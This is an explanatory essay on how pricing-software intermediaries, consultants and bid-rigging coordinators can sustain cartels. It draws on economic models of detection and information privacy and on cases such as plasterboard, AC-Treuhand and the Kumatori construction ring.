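# Coordination through an AI intermediary that alone holds its users' data

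## How an intermediary can coordinate rivals, and what they may fail to see

Hotels, landlords, petrol stations and equipment-rental firms increasingly buy pricing advice from outside data companies, and competitors often use the same one. Each client sends in its sales records, the company feeds them into a pricing model along with other clients' records, and the model returns a recommended price. For example, two hotels on the same seafront might send their bookings and room rates to the same model every night and each receive a recommended rate every morning. Neither sees the other's bookings or recommendation. If both recommended rates are higher than the hotels would have chosen on their own, guests pay more, but it is not obvious what stops either hotel from quietly charging less.

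Regulators are considering whether an intermediary like this can keep rivals' prices high. Conventus Law reported that on 2 March 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority announced an investigation into three competing hotel chains, which it suspects of sharing competitively sensitive information through a data analytics provider.

Competition lawyers called cartels run through a third party "hub-and-spoke" arrangements before pricing software arrived. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, describes these in its *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Hub-and-Spoke Arrangements* as agreements between competitors (the spokes) that a vertically related intermediary (the hub) coordinates. "Vertically related" means that the hub sells to the competitors or buys from them. In the hotel example, the data company is the hub and the hotels that use it are the spokes.

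A hub-and-spoke cartel requires a "rim", an agreement among the rivals themselves. Separate contracts with a shared hub are not enough, since any wholesaler has those with competing shops. *Analyzing Economic Incentives in "Hub-and-Spoke" Conspiracies* (Saravia and Gilbert, 2026) illustrates the rim with Toys "R" Us, the American retailer that pressed its suppliers to restrict sales to cheap warehouse clubs. According to the US Federal Trade Commission, many of the toy makers joined on condition that their competitors did the same, and the retailer assured each that the others would.

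### What a cartel has to do

Harrington (2026), in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, divides effective collusion into three tasks for the firms: settling on an outcome, detecting deviations from it, and punishing them. The usual deviation is secretly undercutting the agreed price.

Settling on an outcome is hard for two hotels because they would need a rate for each type of room on each night, and a way to change it when a conference comes to town. A manufacturer that acts as hub for its retailers can print a suggested retail price, but that price is the same in a busy week and a slow one. A pricing model can revise its recommendations as demand changes and set different ones for different groups of customers. Harrington points out that this makes the collusion more profitable. How closely the prices align depends on what the model maximises. *The Role of Secondary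 Algorithmic Tacit Collusion in Achieving Market Alignment* (Ezrachi and Stucke, 2024) treats alignment as complete when the hub optimises the joint interests of all its users. The model then calculates what both hotels would gain if both charged more, rather than what one would gain by taking guests from the other.

A data company's largest advantage is in noticing deviations. A supplier's sales representative might see the shelf prices when visiting a shop. Some human intermediaries collected figures more systematically, as the Swiss consultancy AC-Treuhand did for chemical producers. A data company routinely receives its users' actual prices as part of its service, and Harrington expects its monitoring to be "near perfect".

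That expectation depends on honest data. Harrington thinks false reports are unlikely because a firm that gives the model wrong prices gets worse advice. This is reasonable if the firm would have to lie for years, but less so if it wants to cheat for a single profitable month. Spector, an economist at the Paris School of Economics, similarly asks what stops a firm in a cartel that exchanges sales reports from undercutting its competitors and misreporting its sales at the same time.

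The classic punishment for cheating is a price war, which hurts everyone who fights it. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) says that retaliation must cost the cheat enough to deter cheating, and that carrying it out must be in the firms' own interest once the cheating has happened. A data company can punish in a more targeted way, by refusing to serve a user that ignores its recommendations. But it would lose that client's fee, so it may not be willing to do so. Saravia and Gilbert raise a similar doubt about Toys "R" Us, which would have lost substantial sales by dropping a major toy brand. An intermediary could also recommend lower rates to the cheat's rivals, who would then fight a price war without knowing it.

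The intermediary needs a reason to coordinate the rivals. Saravia and Gilbert name two common reasons for hubs in general: the rivals can threaten to take their business elsewhere, or they can share the extra profit with the hub. A software vendor can already collect a share through its subscription fee.

### How much detection is enough

A simple calculation shows why monitoring matters. Suppose the two hotels charge the monopoly price and split a profit of 100 equally each period. If one slightly undercuts the other, it takes the whole 100 for one period. If the other notices, both permanently return to competitive prices, which in this example yield zero profit.

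The outcome depends on how much each hotel cares about the future. Economists measure this with the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1: one euro next period is worth δ euros now. If the interest rate per period is R, then δ = 1/(1 + R). A hotel that keeps to the high price earns 50 in every period, and the whole stream is worth

50 + 50δ + 50δ² + … = 50/(1 − δ).

Cheating is worth 100. Keeping to the price is at least as good when 50/(1 − δ) ≥ 100, which requires δ ≥ 1/2. This is the base case in Ivaldi and colleagues. With more firms, each one's share shrinks and the temptation to cheat grows. For n equal firms the threshold is 1 − 1/n, or 0.9 for ten hotels. The threshold also rises with delay, from 0.5 to about 0.84 if two hotels need four periods to react to an undercut.

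Now suppose that an undercut comes to light only with probability q. A cheat who escapes detection goes back to sharing the monopoly profit as if nothing had happened. Keeping to the price is now worthwhile when

50/(1 − δ) ≥ 100 + (1 − q) × δ × 50/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/(1 + q). The threshold is the same for a hotel that plans to cheat in every period until somebody catches it.

| Chance of detection per period (q) | Discount factor needed | Highest interest rate per period at which collusion holds |
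|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 25% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1% |
| 0 | 1 (unattainable) | none |

The last column follows from δ = 1/(1 + R), and collusion holds as long as the interest rate R is no higher than the chance of detection q. Even a fairly small chance of detection can therefore sustain collusion, at least when the punishment is total and permanent, as it is here. With a milder punishment, q has to be higher. At q = 0, no amount of patience sustains collusion, because cheating is never punished.

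The formula holds only if a hotel's own sales are too noisy to reveal that a rival has undercut it, so that an empty night might just be bad luck. This assumption is awkward, because an undercutter takes every guest and the other hotel ought to notice its empty rooms.

Ivaldi and colleagues analyze a version where firms do react to their own sales. Demand sometimes vanishes at random, and a firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether demand failed or its rival cheated. The firms' best scheme is to start a price war of limited length whenever one of them sells nothing, even though nobody cheats in equilibrium. If demand fails in one period out of five and the discount factor is 0.9, a two-period price war is just long enough to deter cheating, according to their formulas. The scheme is then worth about 298 to each firm, compared with 400 if the firms could see each other's prices.

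That gap of roughly a quarter is one measure of what an intermediary could be worth to a cartel. An intermediary with both hotels' true prices can tell bad luck from cheating, so the hotels can avoid needless price wars. The condition δ ≥ 1/(1 + q) doesn't depend on who detects an undercut. Even if neither hotel would ever detect one on its own, q is close to 1 if the data company nearly always does and its discovery leads to punishment.

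### What the users may not see

Users of a shared pricing service may be unable to see the data behind the advice, a rival's deviation, or the fact that anyone is coordinating them at all. These three kinds of ignorance are easy to confuse.

Plaintiffs in American lawsuits over pricing software have described sending data to a common vendor as sharing it with competitors. Harrington rejects this description for vendors that return only recommended prices. Rivals' records influence those prices because the vendor trained its model on them, but he considers the training too complex for a firm to work backwards from its recommendations to a competitor's data. He reports no test of this judgement, and he has disclosed that a defendant in private litigation over such a company had retained him. Even if he is right about individual records, a hotel that receives an unusually high recommendation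 can still guess that demand is strong.

Whether rivals can see one another's deviations depends on the market. Hotels post their rates on booking sites, so one hotel may spot another's discount within minutes while knowing nothing of its bookings. Apartment discounts are harder to see, because a landlord can advertise one rent and then give the first month free. Plaintiffs suing RealPage, the American company whose software recommends apartment rents, allege that it collected the rents tenants actually paid as well as the advertised ones. If so, the intermediary could see discounts that competing landlords could not.

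A user could see all the data and every rival's price and still not know that the model's objective is to maximise its users' combined profits. Ezrachi and Stucke accept that companies may join a pricing service without intending to collude. A manager may think the software simply forecasts demand well. So a court with proof that no hotel could open a rival's files still knows little about whether the hotels could spot a discount, and neither fact establishes what the managers thought they were buying.

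Hiding data from a cartel's members can make the cartel easier to sustain, even though hiding deviations can have the opposite effect. Spector cites work by the economists Takuo Sugaya and Alexander Wolitzky showing that very precise information about competitors can make a firm more likely to cheat, because it helps the firm find the profitable moment. Another example from Ivaldi and colleagues shows how large such an effect can be. Demand is equally likely to be 50% above or 50% below its average, and the monopoly price is the same in both cases. Firms that can see current demand are most tempted to undercut when it is high, which raises the discount factor needed to sustain collusion from 0.5 to 0.6. If only the intermediary sees demand, the firms can weigh only the average gain from cheating, and the threshold returns to 0.5. The cartel would still collapse if nobody, including the intermediary,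 could detect undercutting.

### Three routes to harm

What the users knew also affects the kind of wrong involved. Harrington distinguishes three ways a shared pricing company can harm customers.

One way an intermediary company can coordinate rivals is through a price-fixing agreement with its users. The users agree to hire the company, to follow its recommendations, or both. They know they are coordinating, but they may not see the pooled data or know when another user breaks the agreement.

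Rivals may also agree to exchange information, which can weaken competition even if nobody promises to charge a particular price. Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal (2026) conclude in *Third-Party Pricing Algorithms and Information Sharing* that their theoretical findings support antitrust scrutiny of shared algorithms that incorporate competitors' data.

The remaining route is for the vendor to act alone, without its users' request, approval or knowledge. Harrington (2025), in *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law*, argues that a vendor may have an incentive to recommend supracompetitive prices. These are prices above what independent rivals would set with the same information. The comparison must hold information fixed because a hotel with a better forecast will charge more on a busy weekend even without collusion. The vendor sells to competitors, so if its model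 raises all their profits, it may be able to charge them all a higher fee. But Harrington and Ortner (2025), in *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*, study a vendor with this motive and find that, in their model, it earns more by leaving the average price at its competitive level.

### Advising and acting

Game theorists call the party in the middle a mediator. It collects messages from the players in a game and then either recommends an action to each of them or acts on their behalf. The seafront pricing model is a mediator that receives booking records as messages and recommends room rates.

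A mediator that only advises must satisfy an obedience constraint, meaning that each user does at least as well by following its recommendation as by ignoring it. The user makes this comparison using whatever it can infer from the recommendation. If the model suggests a rate of 240 euros only on busy nights, the hotel that sees this rate knows that tonight is busy and that a small discount would bring in many guests.

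A mediator that depends on its users' private data must also satisfy a truthfulness constraint, which means that each user does at least as well by reporting honestly as by misreporting. For example, one of the hotels might exaggerate its bookings so that the model infers a busy night and recommends a higher price to the other hotel.

When the mediator acts for its users, they choose only whether to sign up, not whether to follow each recommendation. Harrington and Ortner suggest that how often prices change in a market affects whether firms use software that recommends prices or software that sets them. Landlords change rents rarely enough that they can review a recommendation and override it, but petrol prices often change several times a day, so a station may have to let the software set them.

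Software that coordinates rivals can be very crude. Ezrachi and Stucke describe Eturas, an online booking system for travel agencies, whose director emailed agencies encouraging them to cut their online discounts from 4% to between 1% and 3%. The system then automatically capped discounts at 3%. In Spain, competing estate agents and a software developer built a property-listing service that accepted a home only if the agent disclosed a commission of at least 4%. Agents who tried to list a home with a lower commission got a pop-up message explaining the rejection. The Spanish competition authority fined both the estate-agency franchisers and the IT companies.

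We can compare such different cases by asking what information the intermediary has, what the users can see, who punishes a deviation, and what the users know of the scheme's purpose. In the Spanish listing service, the software had each agent's commission, the agents could read the rule on their screens, the software shut out anyone who broke it, and the pop-up made the rule's purpose clear to anyone who saw it. For the two seafront hotels, only the first answer is clear. The model has both hotels' bookings and rates, but a manager can't tell from this morning's recommended rate whether the other hotel is following its own, what would happen if one of them stopped, or whether the model is forecasting demand or running a cartel.

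## Industrial cartels that reported sales to a trusted outsider

Long before hotels sent their bookings to a pricing model, European manufacturers in cartels sent their sales figures to consultants and statistical offices that kept each company's numbers from its competitors. Investigators later seized some of the cartel members' notes, faxes and diaries, so the evidence of who knew what is unusually good.

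The European Commission's *Plasterboard* decision (2002) describes a system that BPB, Knauf, Lafarge and Gyproc, producers of gypsum sheets for interior walls, set up in Germany in autumn 1996. Every quarter, each producer confidentially gave an independent consultant its sales in square metres. The consultant sent back only the total, so a producer could calculate its own market share but not anyone else's.

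The producers' senior executives also told each other their individual sales figures directly, by telephone and sometimes by fax or post to private addresses. BPB's executive kept one table of the figures he got from competitors and another of his own estimates, because he sometimes doubted what they told him. The Commission concluded that the producers used the consultant's total to check these direct exchanges. If the four figures didn't add up to the total, somebody had lied, though a producer that gave the same false figure to the consultant and its competitors would go undetected.

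The copper plumbing tube cartel at first collected its members' sales figures itself. According to a participant's notes reproduced in the European Commission's *Copper Plumbing Tubes* decision (2004), the producers met at Zurich airport in September 1989 and decided against using an external firm, choosing instead to operate "in a closed circle" with "open figures". The group's secretary compiled each company's sales by country in a spreadsheet. The cartel aimed to protect the main producers' home markets and freeze market shares. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) recounts that from 1998 the cartel reported instead to the World Bureau of Metal Statistics, whose statistics contained no company-level figures.

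Producers of low-density polyethylene, a common plastic, similarly reported to a consulting firm and received aggregate figures back. Members of the Italian branch of a graphite cartel used no intermediary. They passed a calculator around the room and each typed in its own sales, so everyone saw only the sum.

Between 1993 and 2000, the Swiss consultancy AC-Treuhand served two cartels in heat stabilisers, which are additives for plastics. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union in *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015), it organised and attended meetings, collected the producers' sales data and supplied them with market data. It also offered to moderate when tensions arose and encouraged the producers to compromise. The firm's general services included auditing reported figures at the participants' own premises. The Court's account does not suggest that the firm recommended prices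 on its own initiative or could punish a producer that cheated.

European Law Blog's *The Shortest Competition Judgment Ever* (2015) suggests a legal reason for a cartel to pay an outsider to supervise its members. A member that supervises the others risks being treated as the ringleader, and a ringleader can't get immunity from fines by confessing. Hiring AC-Treuhand avoided that problem, but one of the producers reported the cartel anyway.

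### Why members might want to know less

When the copper cartel switched to aggregates, its members seem to have shared less detail even as their cooperation became closer. This is puzzling because the standard view, since a 1964 paper by the American economist George Stigler, has been that firms collude more easily when they can see each other's prices and sales.

Sugaya and Wolitzky accept that information helps a cartel detect cheating and adjust its prices to market conditions. Their explanation is the effect that Spector cites, which is that the same information also helps members choose when to cheat.

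Suppose two producers have agreed to stay out of each other's countries. Demand in each country is equally likely to be strong or weak. Entering the other's market costs 40 and earns 100 if demand there is strong, or nothing if it is weak. A producer that can't observe foreign demand expects to gain 50 − 40 = 10 by entering. One that can observe it enters only when demand is strong and gains 60 each time, an average of 30 across strong and weak periods. If entry provokes retaliation that costs 20 in future profits, only the informed producer enters.

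The average of 30 understates the problem because the informed producer decides after seeing that demand is strong. Only a future loss of at least 60 would deter it.

The cartel can tolerate some information, however. A producer that puts the probability of strong demand at w expects to gain 100w − 40, which is less than 20 when w is below 0.6. The agreement therefore survives a vague industry total that moves the producer's estimate from 50% to 55%. Seeing its rival's monthly sales might move the estimate to 90%, and the agreement would then break down.

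Sugaya and Wolitzky extend this reasoning from information about demand to information about what competitors did. A firm that charged a high price in its home market last month probably expected strong demand there. If demand is persistent, that market is probably still worth entering.

### When privacy helps, and when it doesn't

Sugaya and Wolitzky's main theorem applies to cartels that divide up markets. Each firm has a cost advantage in its home market, so the cartel earns the most if every firm charges the monopoly price at home and stays out of the others' markets. Sugaya and Wolitzky call this the home-market principle.

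The theorem assumes that a firm can always tell when a competitor has entered its home market, and that it needs to know only its own costs and that market's demand to set the right price there. It also assumes that firms can observe one another's costs, which lets them punish an entrant as harshly as possible by selling at cost. A more technical assumption is that signals about one price do not directly reveal other prices or the state of demand. Under these conditions, there is a minimum discount factor at which firms respect each other's markets, and more precise information about competitors can raise that minimum but never lower it.

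The paper describes these conditions as "quite special", which seems fair. They exclude the usual benefits of information, so cartel members can use it only to cheat more profitably.

The effect can also be small. In one of their examples, ten firms each have a home market. Demand at a price of zero is 3 or 4 units, and production costs nothing at home and 1 per unit abroad. Exactly half the markets always have high demand, so firms can't infer anything about a particular market from the industry total. If demand in each market stays the same from one period to the next with probability 0.8, their formulas give a minimum discount factor of about 0.79 when firms see only the total and about 0.81 when they see every price and sale. The cartel therefore survives at interest rates of up to about 27% per period in the first case and 24% in the second, so privacy matters in this example only when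 the cartel is already close to breaking down.

However, better information never makes collusion harder if everyone can observe demand and costs and firms react only to public information. Another paper by the same authors shows that full transparency is best for the cartel in standard models of repeated competition with linear demand, including ones where firms set prices for differentiated products. Two hotels on the same seafront look more like these price-setting firms than like copper producers that each have a country to themselves.

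Partial information can sustain a cartel better than either complete information or none. Suppose a firm might fail to notice an intruder in its market, and more precise information improves both detection and the intruder's timing. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's two-firm version, complete information and no information require the same discount factor to sustain the cartel, while some intermediate level of information requires a lower one. An intruder with complete information knows when it will win the market. With no information in the system, nobody notices a failed attempt, so an intruder risks nothing by trying. With partial information, an intruder risks being caught without having won anything.

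The best amount of information falls as demand becomes more persistent, because old data then reveals more about the present. If firms need the data to set their own monopoly prices, the best amount rises as they become more patient.

### An intermediary that gives private instructions

Sugaya and Wolitzky also analyse a mediator that sees every firm's past prices and sends each firm a private recommendation. Demand and costs never change in this example, so there is no market news to hide.

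In a simplified version, a home firm can charge a low price, which keeps a competitor out, or a high price, which earns more but encourages the competitor to enter. The home firm is impatient, so it will accept a low price today only if it can charge a high one tomorrow while the competitor stays out. If the competitor can see prices, the arrangement fails, because the competitor sees the low price, expects the high one next, and enters.

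The mediator can fix this by telling the home firm to alternate between the two prices without telling the competitor which periods have the high price. The competitor then never thinks that a high price is more than 50% likely, and at those odds it stays out. The scheme depends on the mediator's private knowledge, but the competitor can know the whole plan except whether the high prices come in odd or even periods.

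The published proof, however, covers only discount factors between 0.148 and 0.149, which describe extremely impatient firms. According to the paper, the construction was chosen for simplicity, and a more complicated one would widen the range. In a variant with unequal markets, one firm's discount factor is 0.949 and the other's is 0.142. The example proves that such a scheme is possible but gives little reason to expect one in practice.

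### How well the theory fits the cartels

Four of the cartels that Sugaya and Wolitzky discuss (copper tubes, graphite, plasterboard and polyethylene) relied heavily on aggregated data. All except polyethylene also seem to have used the home-market principle to some extent, compared with ten of 20 other cartels in the same survey. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but Sugaya and Wolitzky acknowledge that with four cases it isn't statistically significant.

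The individual cases are less clear than the count suggests. The plasterboard executives knew each other's sales from their telephone calls, so they hadn't given up transparency. In copper, the evidence that producers could easily spot an intruder concerns national certification labels, which restricted cross-border sales at least until 1995, but the switch to aggregates came in 1998. The switch may also have been incomplete, since the European Commission found that one producer, TMX, held tables and notes from 1992 to December 2000, some of which contained competitors' sales volumes.

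Another possible reason to prefer aggregates is that a company may report more willingly, and perhaps more honestly, if its competitors won't see its figure. Sugaya and Wolitzky mention this explanation but point out that some cartels could audit their members' books and so didn't depend on members' willingness to report.

They also doubt that firms in a plainly illegal cartel would aggregate their data to comply with the law. The plasterboard evidence makes this less convincing, since it suggests that members of an illegal cartel may still want the part outsiders can see to look legal. When BPB's German subsidiary withdrew from the consultant's scheme in 1998, Knauf sent it a lawyer's opinion that the statistics posed no competition problem. The European Commission remarked that Knauf was this scrupulous while having other contacts with competitors.

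Wolitzky told MIT News, in *Study offers new view of how cartels work*, that firms under investigation can use the conventional wisdom that collusion requires detailed data to argue that they weren't sharing much information. That defence is weak if collusion can survive on coarse data.

### Detecting what no member can

Withholding information from cartel members need not make cheating harder to detect, because the intermediary can combine observations that are useless on their own.

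Suppose one firm in an industry secretly offers a discount and takes 5 units of monthly sales from each of its sixteen competitors. Each competitor's sales also vary randomly from month to month, independently of the others', with a standard deviation of 10 units. The loss is half a standard deviation, so to any one competitor it looks like an ordinary bad month.

The intermediary adds up the sixteen sales figures. The losses total 16 × 5 = 80. The random variation partly cancels out, so its standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of firms, to 10 × √16 = 40. The combined loss is therefore two standard deviations. In general, if n firms each lose d units and their sales vary independently with standard deviation σ, the combined loss is √n × d/σ standard deviations.

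If the intermediary investigates whenever combined sales are so low that chance alone would produce them one time in twenty, it will catch the discount in about 64% of periods. One competitor applying the same rule to its own sales would catch it in about 13%. For the drop in its own sales to reach two standard deviations, that competitor would have to average sixteen periods of a continuing discount.

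Pooling works less well if the firms' sales move together, because a recession that hits everyone can look a lot like a discount. With a correlation of only 0.1 between any two firms' sales, the combined signal falls from 2 standard deviations to about 1.3.

Publishing only the industry's total sales can sometimes be enough to sustain collusion. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *Information exchange in cartels*, study a version of Stigler's model in which each firm sees only its own noisy sales and collusion is difficult. If a third party publishes accurate total sales, the firms can earn nearly monopoly profits under certain conditions, even though nobody can tell which firm cheated. This works because a price cut tends to raise total sales, and the total is much less noisy than one firm's figures. The finding challenges competition authorities' usual view that exchanges of aggregated data are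 fairly safe.

In the example with sixteen competitors, a published total wouldn't reveal the cheating if the discount only moved 80 units from them to the cheat, because total sales would stay the same. An intermediary with company-level data would see sixteen small losses and one large gain if the cheat reported its sales honestly.

*Collusion through mediated communication in repeated games with imperfect private monitoring* (Aoyagi, 2005) proves a much more general result. In its model, the mediator only advises the players, and any one player may observe another's behaviour poorly. Aoyagi assumes that monitoring is "jointly ε-perfect", meaning that the other players' observations, taken together, reveal each player's behaviour almost perfectly.

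Under that assumption, Aoyagi proves a folk theorem, a result that sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of cooperative outcomes. The players follow their instructions under the threat of a return to the equilibrium of the one-shot game, like the two hotels' return to competitive prices.

The assumption of almost perfect monitoring is demanding. Even the pooled sales of sixteen competitors fail to reveal more than a third of the discounts. A hundred competitors that each lost 5 units would come much closer, with a signal of five standard deviations. The theorem also proves only that a collusive equilibrium exists. Real firms would still have to find it and trust the mediator to run it.

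### What the outsider and the members knew

The law's treatment of these intermediaries has depended on what they did and knew. The European Commission addressed its plasterboard decision to the four producers but not to the consultant who compiled the totals. The fines ranged from €4.32 million for Gyproc to €249.6 million for Lafarge, according to the legal publisher Sdu. In 2008 the Court of First Instance cut BPB's fine by 10% and upheld the others, according to Agence Europe's *Court of First Instance upholds most of fines imposed* (2008).

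AC-Treuhand was held liable despite arguing that it couldn't be party to an agreement restricting competition in heat stabilisers, because it was a consultancy with no presence on that market or any related one. Advocate General Wahl, who advised the Court of Justice on the case, agreed with AC-Treuhand, as Lexgo reported in *Advocate General Wahl issues opinion on liability of cartel facilitators*.

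The Court of Justice rejected this advice. It found nothing in the wording of the EU's cartel prohibition that limits it to companies active on the affected market, and it warned that such a limit would let active contributors to a cartel escape punishment. To hold a company liable for the whole infringement, the Commission must show that the company intended to contribute to the participants' common aims, and that it either knew what the others were doing or planning, or could reasonably have foreseen it and accepted the risk. AC-Treuhand easily met this test because the purpose of its service contracts was to help the cartels.

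The Commission imposed two modest fines of €174,000 each on AC-Treuhand. In an earlier case over organic peroxides, it had imposed only a symbolic fine. AC-Treuhand wanted the new fines calculated from its fees, but the Court accepted a lump sum, reasoning that the fees reflected neither the economic importance of the cartels nor the extent of the firm's participation.

This test would be harder to apply to a software vendor that says it only forecasts demand, and harder still to a client that believes the vendor. A producer in these industrial cartels might not know how much its competitors had sold last quarter, but it knew that it had agreed not to compete with them. At a trade congress in The Hague in May 1998, for example, the heads of the four plasterboard producers each named the share of the German market they wanted. The shares added up to 101%, and the other three tried to persuade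 Gyproc to settle for less. These cases therefore don't show whether an intermediary could coordinate companies that didn't know they were colluding.

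## Bidding rings that kept the winning bid secret

The consultants who served the industrial cartels mostly collected figures on past sales. In Kumatori, a town in Japan's Osaka Prefecture, an intermediary instead told competing builders what to bid and hid the winning bid from most of them, which they would have needed to know in order to cheat.

### The contractors of Kumatori

Kumatori awarded construction work through first-price sealed-bid auctions. Each invited contractor submitted one bid, and the lowest bidder won the job at its bid price. The town set a secret reserve price, the most it planned to pay. It also announced a floor in advance and rejected any bid below it. After each auction, it disclosed the reserve price and made all the bids public.

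An Osaka District Court judgment on the Courts of Japan website describes how a cooperative of local contractors rigged these auctions. Its members took turns winning, following a table the cooperative kept, and called the next winner the "champion". Only the champion estimated the cost of the job and visited the town hall to coax the town's own estimate out of officials. A day or two before the auction, the other bidders picked up a ready-made cost breakdown and were told what to bid. Each winner owed the cooperative 1% of the contract price.

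In August 2006 the town invited five members to bid on rebuilding a public housing complex, the Obara Residences. The reserve price was 657 million yen (about 6.6 million dollars), roughly 17 times the average for the other jobs open to these firms. The head of the cooperative wanted his own company, Imakatsu Construction, to win. He told the members that he would take their copies of the building plans right after the town's briefing. A cooperative employee collected the plans from the other four firms and returned them the day before the auction, so they had little time to estimate costs.

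The cooperative's vice-director, whose own firm was not bidding, acted as the intermediary. He and the head agreed that Imakatsu would bid 630 million yen and everyone else more than 700 million. The court found that they set the other bids this high so that nobody could guess Imakatsu's. On the day of the auction, the vice-director met the firms' representatives near the town hall, stapled a cost breakdown to each one's cover page and showed each a sticky note with an amount on it. The other four firms bid 705, 707, 710 and 723 million yen, and Imakatsu won. The vice-director later received 5.25 million yen, disguised as payment for a building job that didn't exist.

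The police exposed the ring in October 2007. Four people received suspended prison sentences, and the court later inferred bid-rigging in 144 of the 157 contracts that residents had challenged. Winning bids had averaged 96.0% of the reserve price since April 2003, but fell to an average of 76.7% in the first auctions after the exposure.

### Why hiding a bid deters cheating

*The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2024) uses the Kumatori ring to explain why a cartel might hide the winning bid from its own members.

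For example, an auction might have a reserve price of 100, and the job might cost any of the firms 60. A firm that cheats breaks up the ring and loses 30 in future profits. If the designated losers know that the winner will bid b, one of them can bid slightly less and earn almost b − 60. To deter this, b − 60 must be no more than 30, so the winning bid can't exceed about 90.

Now suppose that the intermediary picks the winner's bid at random, with every amount between 88 and 100 equally likely, and tells only the winner. The winning bid averages 94. A loser that bids x within this range wins only if the winner's bid is higher, so its expected gain is

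(x − 60) × (100 − x)/12.

A ring member who cheats by bidding 94 wins half the time and gains 17 on average. The cheater's best bid is 88, which is sure to win and gains 28. That is less than the penalty of 30, so nobody cheats, even though the average price is higher than the ring could sustain openly.

The ring can do even better with a different distribution. In the scheme that Kawai and colleagues derive, the chance that the winner bids b or less is 1 − 30/(b − 60) for values of b from 90 up to 100. Any undercutting bid in this range then gains exactly 30 in expectation. The winner bids the full 100 three times out of four and the average bid is about 98.6, so a fairly small chance of a low bid is enough to deter cheating.

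A ring gains nothing from secrecy when the job is small. With a reserve price of 85 and the same cost and penalty, the winner could announce a bid of 85 and nobody would gain by undercutting it. The theory therefore predicts that rings will hide the winning bid mainly on large jobs.

### Why the winner needs watching too

The designated winner also has a reason to cheat. The intermediary tells the losers to bid above 100, so a winner told to bid 88 could bid 100 instead, still win, and earn 12 more. If it did this every time, the losers would eventually realise that its bid was always 100. A loser could then gain 39 by bidding 99, and the ring would collapse.

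A published bid of 100 doesn't prove that the winner disobeyed, because the intermediary might have recommended 100. To detect cheating, someone has to know both the recommendation and the bid. The town publishes the bid, but only the intermediary and the winner know the recommendation. In the model, if the two don't match, the intermediary tells every firm to bid at cost from then on, and the losers don't need to know why.

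Earlier theories of bidding rings had a simpler solution, in which one of the losers bid just above the winner. The winner would then lose the auction if it raised its bid. But the bidder just above the winner has to know the winning bid almost exactly, so this solution is hard to use when that bid is kept secret.

A ring of at least three firms could keep the winning bid secret without an intermediary. Kawai and colleagues describe a procedure in which two designated losers each pick a random number between 0 and 1 and tell it privately to the winner. The winner adds the numbers, keeps only the fractional part, so that 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3, and converts the result into a bid by a rule everyone knows. If bids are spread evenly between 88 and 100, 0.3 becomes a bid of 91.6. After the auction the two losers reveal their numbers so that everyone can check the winner's bid. Neither loser can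 work out the bid from its own number. The two could do so by sharing their numbers, but the model covers only firms that cheat alone.

### How well the theory fits Kumatori

The main statistical evidence is the gap between the two lowest bids. Kawai and colleagues have data on 63 auctions for firms in Imakatsu's size class. In the Obara auction the gap was 11.4% of the reserve price. In the others it averaged 0.93% and was always below 4%.

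They also calibrate their model to the ring, assuming that nine firms take turns, that a job costs 75% of its reserve price and that firms discount future profits by 10% a year. If the other bidders had known its bid, Imakatsu could safely have bid no more than about 545 million yen. Their formulas give optimal secret bids that range from roughly 575 to 656 million and average about 632 million, close to the actual 630 million. They estimate that random secret bids raise the ring's expected profits by about 56%.

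This is less convincing than it looks, because Imakatsu's bid was not unusual for the ring. It was 95.9% of the reserve price, and the average for auctions in this class was 96.9%. The other four bids were unusually high. The court's account also doesn't mention a random draw. Imakatsu may have bid its usual percentage of a reserve price that the others didn't know, for a job whose plans they had barely seen. Kawai and colleagues acknowledge that such ignorance may have played a role. It would deter cheating in the same way as a random bid, by keeping the losers from predicting the winning bid.

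The calibration also leaves out the town's price floor, which was 549 million yen for this job. Kumatori would have rejected the bid of 545 million yen that the model predicts for a ring without secrets. The assumed cost of 75% of the reserve price is also questionable, because Imakatsu passed the whole job to a subcontractor for 560 million yen, or 85% of the reserve price.

But these two figures also show how valuable the secret could be. A competitor with costs of 560 million yen could have earned nearly 70 million by undercutting Imakatsu's bid if it had known what the bid was. Without knowing, it could have been sure of not being underbid only by bidding the floor and losing 11 million.

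The 56% estimate depends heavily on how often very large jobs come up. In the calibrated model, secrecy raises the winning bid only on jobs with a reserve price above 211 million yen, and the Obara project was the only one in the data above 200 million. For the 63 contracts the firms actually won, the same assumptions imply a gain of about 13%, all from the Obara project.

The model's mediator has no stake in who wins, but at Kumatori the head of the cooperative helped set the bids and effectively owned the winning company. If anyone could have noticed Imakatsu raising its bid, it was the vice-director, whom Imakatsu later paid.

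### Private recommendations in general

In *Mediated Collusion*, Ortner, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2024) study intermediaries that recommend bids in first-price auctions where the firms know each other's costs. They look for correlated equilibria, in which a mediator picks a combination of actions at random and tells each player only its own action. The players know the probabilities the mediator uses, and each is willing to obey its recommendation. In their version, a firm that disobeys also faces a penalty, such as a return to competitive bidding in later auctions.

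Kawai and colleagues use a scheme of this kind in one of their proofs, and a version with two firms shows how it works. The reserve price is 100 and the cost is 60, as before, but the penalty is only 15. The firms submit equal bids instead of taking turns, and the town draws lots.

Without secrets, the highest bid the firms can sustain is 90. Each firm then has an even chance of earning 30, so its expected profit is 15. A firm that slightly undercuts the other is sure to earn nearly 30 but pays the penalty of 15, so it gains nothing.

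With an intermediary, they can do better. It privately tells each firm to bid 100 with probability 3/4 and 90 with probability 1/4, independently of what it tells the other. A firm told to bid 100 has these options:

| What the firm does | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Obeys, and shares the job if the other firm also bids 100 | 3/4 × 20 = 15 |
| Bids just under 100 | 3/4 × 40 − 15 = 15 |
| Bids just under 90 | 30 − 15 = 15 |

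It has no reason to disobey, and a slightly larger penalty would make obedience strictly better. A firm told to bid 90 expects 26.25 if it obeys and at most 15 if it doesn't. The town pays about 95.6 on average, compared with 90 when the firms have no secrets.

### What the auctioneer publishes

The scheme works only because the town publishes the losing bids. Ortner and colleagues find that the cartel's maximum profit rises with the size of the penalty and with how much the auctioneer discloses about the bids.

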